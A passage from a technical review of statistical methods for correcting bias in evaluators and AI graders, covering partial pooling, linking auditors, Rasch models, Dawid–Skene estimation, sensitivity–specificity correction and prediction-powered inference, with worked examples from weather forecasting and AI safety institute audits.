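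The exception is Dabernig, Mayr and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous Ensemble Post-Processing for Multiple Lead Times with Standardized Anomalies*, where separate models won by a small margin. They forecast temperatures at 39 stations in the Italian Alps, 12 to 120 hours ahead. To make lead times comparable, they converted each observation y to a standardised anomaly:

**ỹ = (y − μ) / s**

Here μ is the normal temperature for that time of day and year, and s is the usual variation around it. They converted the forecasts in the same way, using the weather model's own normals, and fitted one regression to all the lead times. This single regression was slightly less accurate than separate regressions at the three-hourly times the weather model forecasts. It was equally accurate over all ten-minute steps because it was better at filling in the times between.

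An intermediate version shared the regression but kept separate normals for the observations, and it did about as well as fully separate models. The fully joint version's small loss therefore seems to come from sharing the observations' normals. Even that version calculated the forecasts' normals separately for each lead time. Much of the bias correction comes from those normals, so the study supports sharing a regression's coefficients more than sharing a bias.

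### Partial pooling

Languages and hazard categories have no natural order, so a curve can't be drawn across them. Partial pooling instead estimates the evaluator's bias in each setting as a weighted average of its average error in that setting and its overall bias across settings.

Suppose the overall bias b is known. The average error in one setting is b + d + ē, where d is the setting's departure, with variance τ², and ē is the average of n random errors, with variance σ²/n. Give the setting's own average a weight w and the overall bias a weight 1 − w. The estimate is then b + w(d + ē), while the true bias is b + d, so the mean squared error is

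**w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²**

The first term is the random error that the estimate lets in, and the second is the real difference that it leaves out. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

**w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)**

Full weight on the setting's own average (w = 1) gives a separate correction for each setting, and no weight (w = 0) gives a single correction for all settings. At the break-even sample size, σ²/τ², the weight is one half.

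For the pass/fail grader with a random error variance of 0.16 and a spread of 5 percentage points, the weight is 0.2 with 16 calibration cases per language, 0.5 with 64 and 0.86 with 400. If the grader's pass rate is 5 points too high overall and 13 points too high on 16 Swahili cases, the Swahili correction is 5 + 0.2 × (13 − 5) = 6.6 points.

The overall bias must also be estimated, which adds a little error. With ten languages and 64 cases in each, partial pooling leaves a typical error of 3.7 points, compared with 5.0 for either a single correction or separate ones. The advantage is largest near the break-even point, where neither a single correction nor separate ones are clearly better.

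### Estimating the spread

These figures assume that τ is known, but it usually has to be estimated from the same calibration cases. Average errors vary across settings because of both real differences in bias and random error, so their expected variance is τ² + σ²/n. Subtracting σ²/n from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ².

This estimate is poor when there are few settings. For ten languages with 16 cases each, the expected variance is 125 squared points, of which 100 is random error and 25 is the real spread. A variance calculated from ten numbers is typically off by 47%, or about 59 squared points in this example, which is more than twice the real spread. If the errors are roughly normal, subtracting the random error from the calculated variance gives zero or less about 38% of the time. The usual practice is then to set τ to zero, which makes partial pooling apply the same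 correction to every setting.

More cases per language help, but they don't make up for having very few languages. With 64 cases in each of three languages, the estimated spread is still zero or less 39% of the time, even though the true spread is 5 points.

Moderate errors in the weight do little harm. If the best weight is 0.5, using 0.3 or 0.7 raises the mean squared error by only 16%. A Bayesian analysis averages over a range of plausible spreads instead of using a single value. It requires a prior distribution, which describes which values are likely before seeing the data. With three or four settings, the result will depend heavily on that prior.

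### When one setting is unlike the others

Partial pooling assumes that the settings are exchangeable, meaning that before we see the errors, we have no reason to expect a larger or smaller bias in one setting than in another. The biases can differ, but they must be plausible draws from one common distribution.

Suppose the grader's pass rate is 20 percentage points too high in Swahili and unbiased in nine other languages, with 64 calibration cases in each. The spread of the biases across the ten languages is about 6.3 points, so each language's own average gets a weight of about 0.6. Compared with separate corrections, partial pooling lowers the typical error in the other nine languages from 5.0 to 3.4 points, but raises it to 7.7 in Swahili because it pulls the Swahili estimate towards those of languages with a different bias. The average error across languages falls, but this is little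 help to an auditor concerned mainly with the worst language.

If an auditor has reason to expect such a difference, the model should include it. For example, an auditor who knows that graders saw little Swahili text in training could pool Swahili only with similar languages. Alternatively, the auditor could fit a regression of bias on the amount of training text and pull each estimate towards the fitted line instead of the overall average. A smooth curve across lead times uses the same idea, with lead time as the known difference.

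In 1956 Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, the separate sample averages are not the best estimates in terms of total squared error. In 1961 he and Willard James published a formula that has a lower expected total whatever the true values are, provided the errors are normal and equally variable. The formula pools information by pulling every estimate towards a common point, more strongly when the estimates are close together. The guarantee covers only the total, not each estimate, as in the Swahili example.

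Herbert Robbins developed empirical Bayes methods in the same period. These methods estimate the common distribution from the data and then use it as the prior for each case. Estimating τ and calculating w does the same thing. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris connected the two lines of work. Their best-known example used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 times at bat to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Pulling the early averages towards their common mean reduced total squared error by a factor of about 3.5.

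### Partial pooling in AI evaluation

Researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to pool results in this way, but mostly to estimate a system's performance on many tasks, not a grader's bias. In Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its parameters α and β act like α earlier successes and β earlier failures. After y successes in n attempts, the estimated success rate is

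**(y + α) / (n + α + β)**

This is partial pooling again. The task's own results get a weight of n/(n + α + β), where α + β replaces σ²/τ².

Longjohn and colleagues illustrate the method with two AI models and three tasks. Model B is truly better on a task with only 200 questions, where it answers 115 correctly and model A answers 100. The models tie on the other two tasks, which are much larger. Without pooling, an interval from resampling the questions can't separate the models, while the pooled analysis correctly favours B. But each prior in this example carried as much weight as about 4,000 earlier questions, with a success rate of 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so the pooled analysis favoured B before it used any results. The example shows how the calculation works, but it isn't evidence that pooling is more accurate.

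*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) examines how to predict an AI system's performance over 60 attempts at each task from only five. One measure was the chance that all 60 attempts succeed. A system with a true success rate of 90% on a task will succeed in all five attempts 59% of the time. Anyone who took that record at face value would predict success on all 60 attempts, but the real chance is about 0.2%.

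Pooling avoids this because other tasks show that a perfect record over five attempts often belongs to a task with a lower success rate. Tironi and colleagues fitted a mixture of one to four beta distributions to the results on all the tasks. For a single beta distribution, the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks, is

**B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)**

where B is the beta function. They compared the estimates with results from 80 recorded attempts per task, for 104 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the average error in percentage points. It combines the chance of 60 successes with a second measure, based on the chance of at least one success.

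| Benchmark group | Tasks | Each task's own rate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (competition mathematics) | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Math (competition mathematics) | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The gain was largest with 3,600 tasks, as expected if more tasks give a better estimate of the common distribution. However, the models and the difficulty also differed. One beta distribution was always enough to fit that group, so the gain there came from pooling rather than from the more flexible mixture.

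Pooling did worse when there was no need to extrapolate. When tasks already had as many recorded attempts as the measure required, a direct estimate that counts combinations of those attempts was more accurate than pooling in every comparison. Even simple success rates were more accurate than pooling on the two mathematics groups. For the measure based on at least one success in 60 attempts, simple rates became more accurate than pooling at about 40 attempts per task.

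Tironi and colleagues also pooled across prompts to estimate how much a system's score changes with the wording of its instructions. On average, the pooled estimates had 46% less error than those from a comparable method that used only the observed results. But a method that also used information about the prompts, such as a numerical summary of each prompt's text, was more accurate than pooling on one of the three benchmarks, and on another when it had more data. Using what is known about how settings differ can therefore give better estimates than treating the settings as exchangeable.

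*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses partial pooling to decide when an evaluation has run long enough. The software pools results across the items in a group, such as one model on one task, and stops the evaluation when the estimate is precise enough. In nine tests of about 200 items with ten attempts each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch did not compare it with an unpooled version, so these savings don't measure the benefit of pooling.

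Two of its design choices would also matter for bias correction. The method requires the observations within each group to be exchangeable, and Pilditch recommends separating groups by any factor that may systematically affect performance. Using broader groups requires less data but can hide real differences. When the success rate is below 1%, the software by default treats the uncertainty as five times as wide, because stopping early could miss a rare but important success.

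### Borrowing from neighbours and from equal weights

Weather services also pool more when data is scarce. The German weather service's ModelMIX, which Primo and colleagues describe, fits wind gusts of up to 27 knots separately for each location. Gusts above 33 knots are too rare for that, so ModelMIX groups locations with similar climates into nine clusters. A final step, which converts wind speeds into warning probabilities, uses one fit for all locations.

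Sharing information between places with similar climates is often safer than sharing it between places that are close together. A station in a valley may have more in common with one in another valley 100 km away than with one on the nearest peak. Corrections from the nearby open sea would not have helped the wave forecasts within the Great Barrier Reef. Where conditions change slowly from place to place, close neighbours are a reasonable choice, and they helped make fitted weights useful in Peña and van den Dool's study of Pacific temperatures.

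Consensus weights can be pooled too. Ridge regression can choose the weights of m evaluators by minimising

**Σ (y − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/m)²**

The first sum is the squared error on past cases, and the second penalizes departures from equal weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights approach those of a plain average. This method gives the same weights as assuming beforehand that each weight is normally distributed around 1/m with variance σ²/λ, so λ sets the spread of the weights just as τ sets the spread of biases. Siegert and Stephenson made nearly the same assumption when they held their climate models' weights close together.

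When a consensus covers many settings, the penalty can pull each evaluator's weight in one setting towards its weights in the others, instead of towards equal weights. This is useful when one evaluator is consistently better than the rest, because pulling towards equal weights would lose some of that advantage.

### Correcting people one at a time

Human forecasters offer a direct test of whether each evaluator needs its own correction. Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, worked with people's probability forecasts of future events. Their correction multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one number and adds another:

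**corrected log-odds = γ × log-odds + c**

The multiplier γ makes forecasts more or less extreme, and c shifts them all up or down. Turner and colleagues tried the correction before and after averaging, and averaged in both probabilities and log-odds. They also compared using the same γ and c for everyone with using separate values for each person. They estimated the separate values with a hierarchical model, which partially pools them across people.

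Among the methods with a common pair, the best corrected each forecast first and then averaged in log-odds. It lowered the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, by 26.7% compared with a simple average, and did better on 86% of questions. Giving each person their own partially pooled correction raised the improvement to 28.2% but beat the simple average on slightly fewer questions (85%).

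Most of the gain therefore came from correcting a bias that the forecasters shared, and individual corrections added little. The order of correction and averaging matters less than it seems to here. With the same γ and c for everyone, correcting the log-odds before averaging them gives the same result as correcting their average. Any gap between those two versions must come from estimating γ and c from individual forecasts in one case and from their averages in the other.

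## What can be corrected when the true score is unknown?

Without any known answers, a panel can usually find out how its evaluators differ from one another, but not how far the whole panel is from the truth. Correcting each evaluator towards the panel's average doesn't bring that average any closer to the true score. In the first example, three evaluators scored an AI system 82, 76 and 67 in English. Their average was 75 and the true score was 70. Measured against the average, their biases are +7, +1 and −8. Subtracting these changes every score to 75, which is still 5 points too high.

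The same thing happens with any scores, because deviations from an average add up to zero:

**Σᵢ (xᵢₛ − x̄ₛ) = Σᵢ xᵢₛ − m x̄ₛ = 0**

Here x̄ₛ is the average score from the m evaluators in setting s. With equal weights, correcting each evaluator's score shifts this average by the mean correction, which is zero in this case.

Comparing each evaluator with the average of the others doesn't help either. By this measure, A is 10.5 too high, B is 1.5 too high and C is 12 too low. These differences again add up to zero, so the corrected scores of 71.5, 74.5 and 79 still average 75. C's score, which was the closest to the true score, is now the farthest from it.

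The main danger is that correction hides the evaluators' disagreement. A reader who sees scores of 67, 76 and 82 can tell that someone is wrong, but three scores of 75 look like strong confirmation. Similarly, the AI weather models that all forecast hurricanes too weak would have looked fairly accurate when compared with their own average.

These relative corrections are also useful when an evaluator is missing. Without C, subtracting +7 from A's score and +1 from B's still brings both to 75. The consensus remains 5 points too high, but it no longer depends on which evaluators took part.

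### Linking auditors who tested different settings

Relative corrections are most valuable when auditors divide the work. Suppose the score is the percentage of unsafe responses, and the true score is 30% in all three settings. Auditor A gives scores 10 points too high and tests settings 1 and 2. Auditor B is accurate and tests settings 2 and 3.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
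| True score | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A reports | 40 | 40 | – |
| B reports | – | 30 | 30 |
| Plain average | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| Linked estimate | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The plain averages make the system look safest in setting 3, though only the auditor changed. The linked estimate uses setting 2, where both auditors tested the same system and A scored it 10 points higher than B. These scores don't show which auditor is right, so the estimate subtracts 5 points from A's scores and adds 5 to B's. This corrects the comparison between settings but leaves each setting's estimated score 5 points too high.

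MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, use this model for panels that judge research or grant proposals. They write each score as the object's value plus the assessor's bias plus random error, and trace the approach to Ronald Fisher's analysis of crop trials. Adding any constant to all the values and subtracting it from all the biases leaves the fit to the scores unchanged, so MacKay and colleagues adopt the convention that the biases add up to zero, which doesn't show that the assessors are unbiased on average.

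In a simulation with 3,000 objects and 15 assessors, whose biases had a standard deviation of 15 points, plain averages of two assessors' scores per object were off by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per object with plain averaging, but only two or three with Fisher's method. Weighting each score by the assessor's stated confidence reduced the error by about another point. Some of the remaining error must have been the same for every object, because the average bias of 15 such assessors is typically about 4 points from zero.

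Linking auditors requires some overlap in the settings they test. If A tested only settings 1 and 2 and B only settings 3 and 4, we couldn't tell a stricter auditor from a safer setting. The overlap can be indirect, with A linked to C through B, but every link adds random error. In the three-setting example, suppose each auditor has four independent cases per setting and a random error of 10 points on each case. The comparison between settings 1 and 3 is then typically off by 12 points without the correction and 10 with it. The improvement is small because estimating the gap between the auditors adds nearly as much error as correcting it removes.

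The correction also requires each auditor's bias to stay the same across settings. If A reads 10 points high only in setting 2, A reports 30 and 40, and B still reports 30 and 30. The plain averages are 30, 35 and 30, but the linked estimates are 25, 35 and 35. The correction makes setting 1 look 10 points safer than setting 3, though the two are equally safe. This error can't be detected from the data because the model fits all four scores exactly. If B had also tested setting 1, the gap between the auditors would have been 0 there and 10 in setting 2, making the change in bias obvious.

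### Strict and lenient raters

Exam boards face the same problem when each essay goes to only a few of many markers. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre introduced in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it in a form equivalent to

**log [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = ability − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ**

The model has an ability parameter for each person, a difficulty for each task, a severity for each rater, and a threshold for each step between neighbouring grades. An automated grader can be modelled as another rater.

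A rater's severity is constant in log-odds, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A rater who is one unit stricter lowers a 50% chance of passing to 27%, but a 90% chance only to 77%. As in MacKay and colleagues' model, the data can't determine one constant, because making everyone more able and every rater stricter by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

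That constant matters when one group of raters may be lenient as a whole. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model separately to human raters and to large language models (LLMs). If each fit sets its own average severity to zero, as is common, the results can rank the LLMs by severity but can't show whether all of them are more lenient than the humans.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, put humans and automated graders into one regression, which estimates the difference between them. Their simplest version codes the automated grader as +1 and the human as −1, so the intercept is the average of the two. Anyone who trusts the human should therefore use the regression's predicted score for the human rather than the intercept. Another version tests whether a grader favours particular AI systems. The examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate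 the method but don't measure how biased real graders are.

Researchers disagree about what to do when a rater's severity varies. *Rating the Raters* (2026) follows the Rasch tradition of treating poor fit as information about the raters or the items, not as a reason to change the model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) argues that assuming constant severity may be unrealistic. But estimating a fully separate severity for each rater in each setting brings back the zero-sum problem, because each setting then has its own undetermined constant. The stricter Rasch approach seems more useful for this purpose, since it at least shows the panel where linking has failed.

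### Inferring the true answers from agreement

With pass/fail verdicts, it is sometimes possible to estimate the graders' accuracy without any known answers. Suppose three graders make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on answers that should pass and answers that should fail. Write gᵢ for twice grader i's accuracy minus one, so that a perfect grader has g = 1 and a coin toss has g = 0. Two graders then agree with probability

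**(1 + gᵢgⱼ) / 2**

If graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the products of their g values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives g₁² = 0.64, so g₁ is 0.8 and grader 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the general problem for medical records in which patients' true responses were unknown. Their method allows several categories, each with its own error rates. It can start from the majority verdict on each item and estimate how often each rater gives each verdict for each true answer. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable true answers, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

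The calculation assumes that graders' errors are independent given the true answer, and it can fail when they aren't. Suppose grader 1 is 90% accurate, while graders 2 and 3 are 70% accurate and always give the same verdict, perhaps because they are versions of one model. Graders 2 and 3 each agree with grader 1 on 66% of answers and with each other on all of them. The calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for graders 2 and 3 and only 66% for grader 1, the most accurate of the three.

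Three graders are too few to detect this mistake. Their verdicts on an item form eight possible patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. The general model also has seven unknowns, two error rates per grader and the true pass rate, which leaves no data to test it. More graders would help, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) describes a newer method, CARE, that models correlated judges without labels. Such a method must still assume something about the form of the correlation.

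Agreement also can't show whether graders are mostly right or mostly wrong. Three graders who are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree exactly as often as the three above. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) settles this by siding with the majority, which is reasonable unless most graders make the same mistake. Two graders provide too little information even for the simple calculation. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's method with two AI classifiers and starts it from 400 human labels.

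### Anchors

An anchor is a case whose true answer was established independently of the evaluators being corrected. It sets the overall level of the scores, which linking can't do. If experts establish that the true score in setting 3 is 30, then B is accurate there, A is 10 too high, and the linked estimates all drop from 35 to 30. If the auditors' biases are constant, this also corrects the level in setting 1, which then needs no anchor of its own.

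Most anchors are responses that experts have labelled safe or unsafe. They test the grading but not the rest of an audit, such as the choice of prompts. Auditing a system with known behaviour can test the whole process. For example, a developer might program a system to answer a random 30% of harmful requests unsafely and give it to auditors without telling them the figure. An auditor who reports 40% on a large sample has an overall bias of 10 percentage points.

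Anchors built to have a known score may not come out as intended. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes test questions generated to measure AI systems' behavioural tendencies. The generator gave each question a target range on a scale from −3 to +3, and a separate rater then judged the range from the finished question. The rater matched the target exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. It tended to widen short ranges that stopped at 0 and narrow long ones. The comparison doesn't establish whether the questions or the rater caused these differences, so built anchors need checking before they are used as the truth.

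### Correcting for false alarms and missed cases

Anchors also allow a different kind of correction, which estimates a grader's two error rates instead of its average bias. The sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe responses that the grader flags. The specificity, Sp, is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true unsafe rate is T, the grader flags T × Se correctly and (1 − T)(1 − Sp) by mistake, so the observed rate is

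**x = T·Se + (1 − T)(1 − Sp)**

Solving for T gives

**T = (x + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, an observed rate of 20% implies a true rate of (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8, or 12.5%. When the true rate is 50%, the observed rate is also 50%, because the false alarms and missed cases cancel.

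| True unsafe rate | Observed rate | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +10 |
| 12.5% | 20% | +7.5 |
| 25% | 30% | +5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 70% | −5 |

The grader has the same two error rates in every row, but its bias runs from +10 to −5. The bias depends only on how often the system is unsafe in each language, though anyone who measured it in several languages would conclude that it depends on the language itself. If true rates varied between languages with a standard deviation of 20 points, this grader's bias would have a between-setting spread of 4 points. Separate corrections would then need about 60 calibration cases per language to beat a single shared correction. Estimating the two error rates once, from all the languages together, could replace the separate corrections.

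Two parameters are enough if the grader's error rates are the same in every setting, so this is worth checking before fitting a separate bias for each one. If the rates differ, for example because the grader misses more unsafe responses in Swahili, the settings need separate error rates or partial pooling.

When unsafe responses are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can cause a large relative error in the corrected rate. At a true rate of 1%, the same grader flags 10.8% of responses, and more than nine in ten of those flags are false. If someone estimates the specificity at 0.91 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate is 2.2%, more than double the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide human labels between safe and unsafe responses to limit this uncertainty. If the observed rate is 20% and the two error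 rates are similar, the rule is to label about four truly safe responses for every truly unsafe one.

### Combining a few human labels with many AI grades

AI graders are cheap, so an auditor might have 10,000 AI verdicts and only 100 human labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, takes the grader's rate on all the responses and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. This is ordinary bias correction, with added formulas for the uncertainty. A tuned version, PPI++, works from the human labels instead:

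**T = human rate + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled responses − grader's rate on labelled responses)**

If the grader flags fewer responses in the labelled sample than elsewhere, that sample was probably safer than average, so the formula raises the human rate. The multiplier λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the human ones. Setting λ = 0 leaves the human rate unchanged, and λ = 1 gives essentially plain PPI.

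The standard formulas give the typical errors below, in percentage points, for 100 randomly chosen human labels, a very large number of AI grades, and a grader whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

| True unsafe rate | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ | Sensitivity–specificity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

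At a true rate of 50%, PPI++ with the 100 labels is about as precise as 280 labels without the grader. At 5%, it is only as precise as about 134, and both plain PPI and the sensitivity–specificity correction do worse than ignoring the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as the other two corrections.

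Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI responses. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels. The 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity–specificity correction, which is most of the range from 0 to 1.

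But applying the usual formula to the 41 to 49 human labels alone gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the AI graders appear to have added nothing. They were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect. Results from a larger dataset also suggest that weak graders add little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If it was equally accurate whichever response people preferred, 100 human labels with PPI++ would give the same precision as about 116 human labels alone. The paper's own method uses only the comparisons where a classifier expects the AI and the human to agree.

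Lee and colleagues work out when the sensitivity–specificity correction does better than using the same labels for a direct human estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to do better for at least some true rates. At 0.9, it does better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. A well-trained safety system should be unsafe far less than 17% of the time, so auditors with few labels will often get a better estimate directly from those labels.

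The sensitivity–specificity correction requires less of the anchors than PPI does, because PPI assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being scored. If the labels come from a language where half the responses are unsafe, PPI estimates the bias of the grader above as zero, which leaves a 7.5-point error in a language where the true rate is 12.5%. The sensitivity–specificity correction stays accurate as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both languages, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

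It can therefore pool labels from many settings. With ten languages, 16 random labels in each and true unsafe rates of about 10%, estimates from human labels alone are typically off by 7.5 points in each language. Using PPI++ separately in each language reduces this error to 5.9 points, and estimating one pair of error rates from all 160 labels reduces it to 3.0. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) offers a compromise that applies PPI within each problem, then partially pools the results by pulling them towards the AI predictions.

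### Certifying that a system is safe enough

An auditor may only need to know whether the unsafe rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate that an imperfect grader would report, then lower that rate to allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. With the same 0.9 grader, a 25% limit becomes 30% before it is lowered. The table applies their formula to 100 human labels, 25 of them unsafe, and 10,000 AI grades, with a 5% risk of passing a system exactly at the limit.

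| Evidence | System passes if its estimated unsafe rate is below |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 17.9% |
| AI grades, with error rates estimated from the 100 labels | 18.8% |
| AI grades, with error rates known exactly | 24.1% |

The 10,000 AI grades barely help because the grader's error rates are uncertain. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating these rates the "oracle gap". In their experiments, methods based on PPI usually recognised safe systems more often than their own test did. They accept this because their test also shows how the grader errs, which helps in choosing a better grader.

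### Do anchors carry over to a new system?

The strongest objection to reusing anchors is that a grader's error rates may depend on the system it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. By those answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of one AI grader, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

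The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than Qwen. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. In mathematics, where the judge's quality didn't clearly differ between the two models, the shared correction still turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

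Changes in a grader's accuracy distort the correction less when the grader is strong. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on the anchors, but its specificity is only 0.85 on a new system whose true unsafe rate is 12.5%. It flags 24.4% of responses, and correcting with the anchor rates gives 18.0%, which is still wrong but much closer to the truth. If the new system is easier to grade and the specificity is 0.95, the grader flags 15.6% and the same correction gives 7.0%, which is farther from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

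Built test systems may be especially unrepresentative, because scripted unsafe behaviour is likely to be blatant. Suppose a grader catches 95% of scripted unsafe responses but only 70% of a real system's subtler ones, and passes 95% of safe responses in both cases. A true unsafe rate of 20% then appears as 18%. An auditor who used the built systems as anchors would correct this to 14.4%, making the real system look safer than the raw score did.

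Correcting each group separately doesn't solve this for groups without anchors. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts AI judges group by group and warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

Mislabelled anchors cause a different problem, because every correction moves the score towards what the labellers would have reported. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe, the grader is perfect, and the human labellers get a random 5% of labels wrong. They mislabel far more safe responses than unsafe ones, because there are more of them, and so report an unsafe rate of 14%. Both PPI and the sensitivity–specificity correction would change the grader's correct 10% to 14%. More labels of the same quality would make the estimate more precise but leave it centred on 14%.

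*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites earlier research that found label errors are common in widely used test sets and affect how models rank. Safety labels may be less reliable still, since experts can disagree about what counts as unsafe. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods may need to treat the true answer in such cases as unknown, which would bring back Dawid and Skene's assumptions.

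An auditor can check whether anchors carry over by labelling some of the new system's own responses, but this takes many labels when failures are rare. Detecting a fall in the grader's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 takes about 64 unsafe responses. If 5% of responses are unsafe, finding that many by random sampling means labelling nearly 1,300. Labelling only the responses that the grader flags would need far fewer labels, but it would not reveal the unsafe responses that the grader misses.

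## How do safety auditors' scores differ between test settings?

Evaluators who run the same test on the same AI system can get results several percentage points apart, and the gap varies between tests. The AI graders that auditors use also make different errors in different languages, sometimes in opposite directions. There is much less evidence about the biases of the auditors themselves, because joint tests have mostly divided the languages among institutes instead of having every institute score the same system in every language.

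An auditor first chooses scenarios, such as requests for help with fraud. The auditor then runs the system in a way that brings out the behaviour of interest, a step called elicitation. People or AI graders judge each output, and the auditor combines their judgements into a score. Two auditors can make different choices at every step.

| Step | Choices that can change the score |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Which harms to include, how to translate them, which country's laws apply |
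| Elicitation | Instructions, tools, randomness, computing budget, number of attempts |
| Grading | Who grades, what counts as a failure, how to treat borderline cases |
| Aggregation | Which results to leave out, how to weight scenarios, average or best attempt |

### Different ideas of what is unsafe

The same scenario can have different correct answers for different auditors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses by Canadian law. One prompt, meant to be a harmful request, concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was not harmful under Canadian law. An auditor in a country where the copyright still applied could have been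 right to fail a response that was acceptable in Canada.

Definitions of failure matter even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the institutes' test of two agents. Some of the tasks were harmless but vague enough to go wrong. An agent failed such a task if it did something harmful, refused outright or couldn't operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in some failure of execution. An auditor who counted only harmful acts would rate the agents as safer from the same transcripts.

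Annotators also differed in how readily they marked a task "not applicable" instead of choosing pass or fail. The published formula divides passes by all tasks, so a "not applicable" lowers the pass rate just as a failure does.

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each company used its own tests. This is useful for finding problems, but when two companies use different tests, a gap between their results doesn't show which company is stricter.

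### The same test with a different set-up

The oldest and cleanest comparison of evaluators dates from late 2024, when the US, UK and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives results for two of the benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and SQuAD2.0 (reading questions, some of them unanswerable). Neither measures safety, but all three institutes scored the same model in both settings.

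| Score out of 100 | Singapore | UK | US | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

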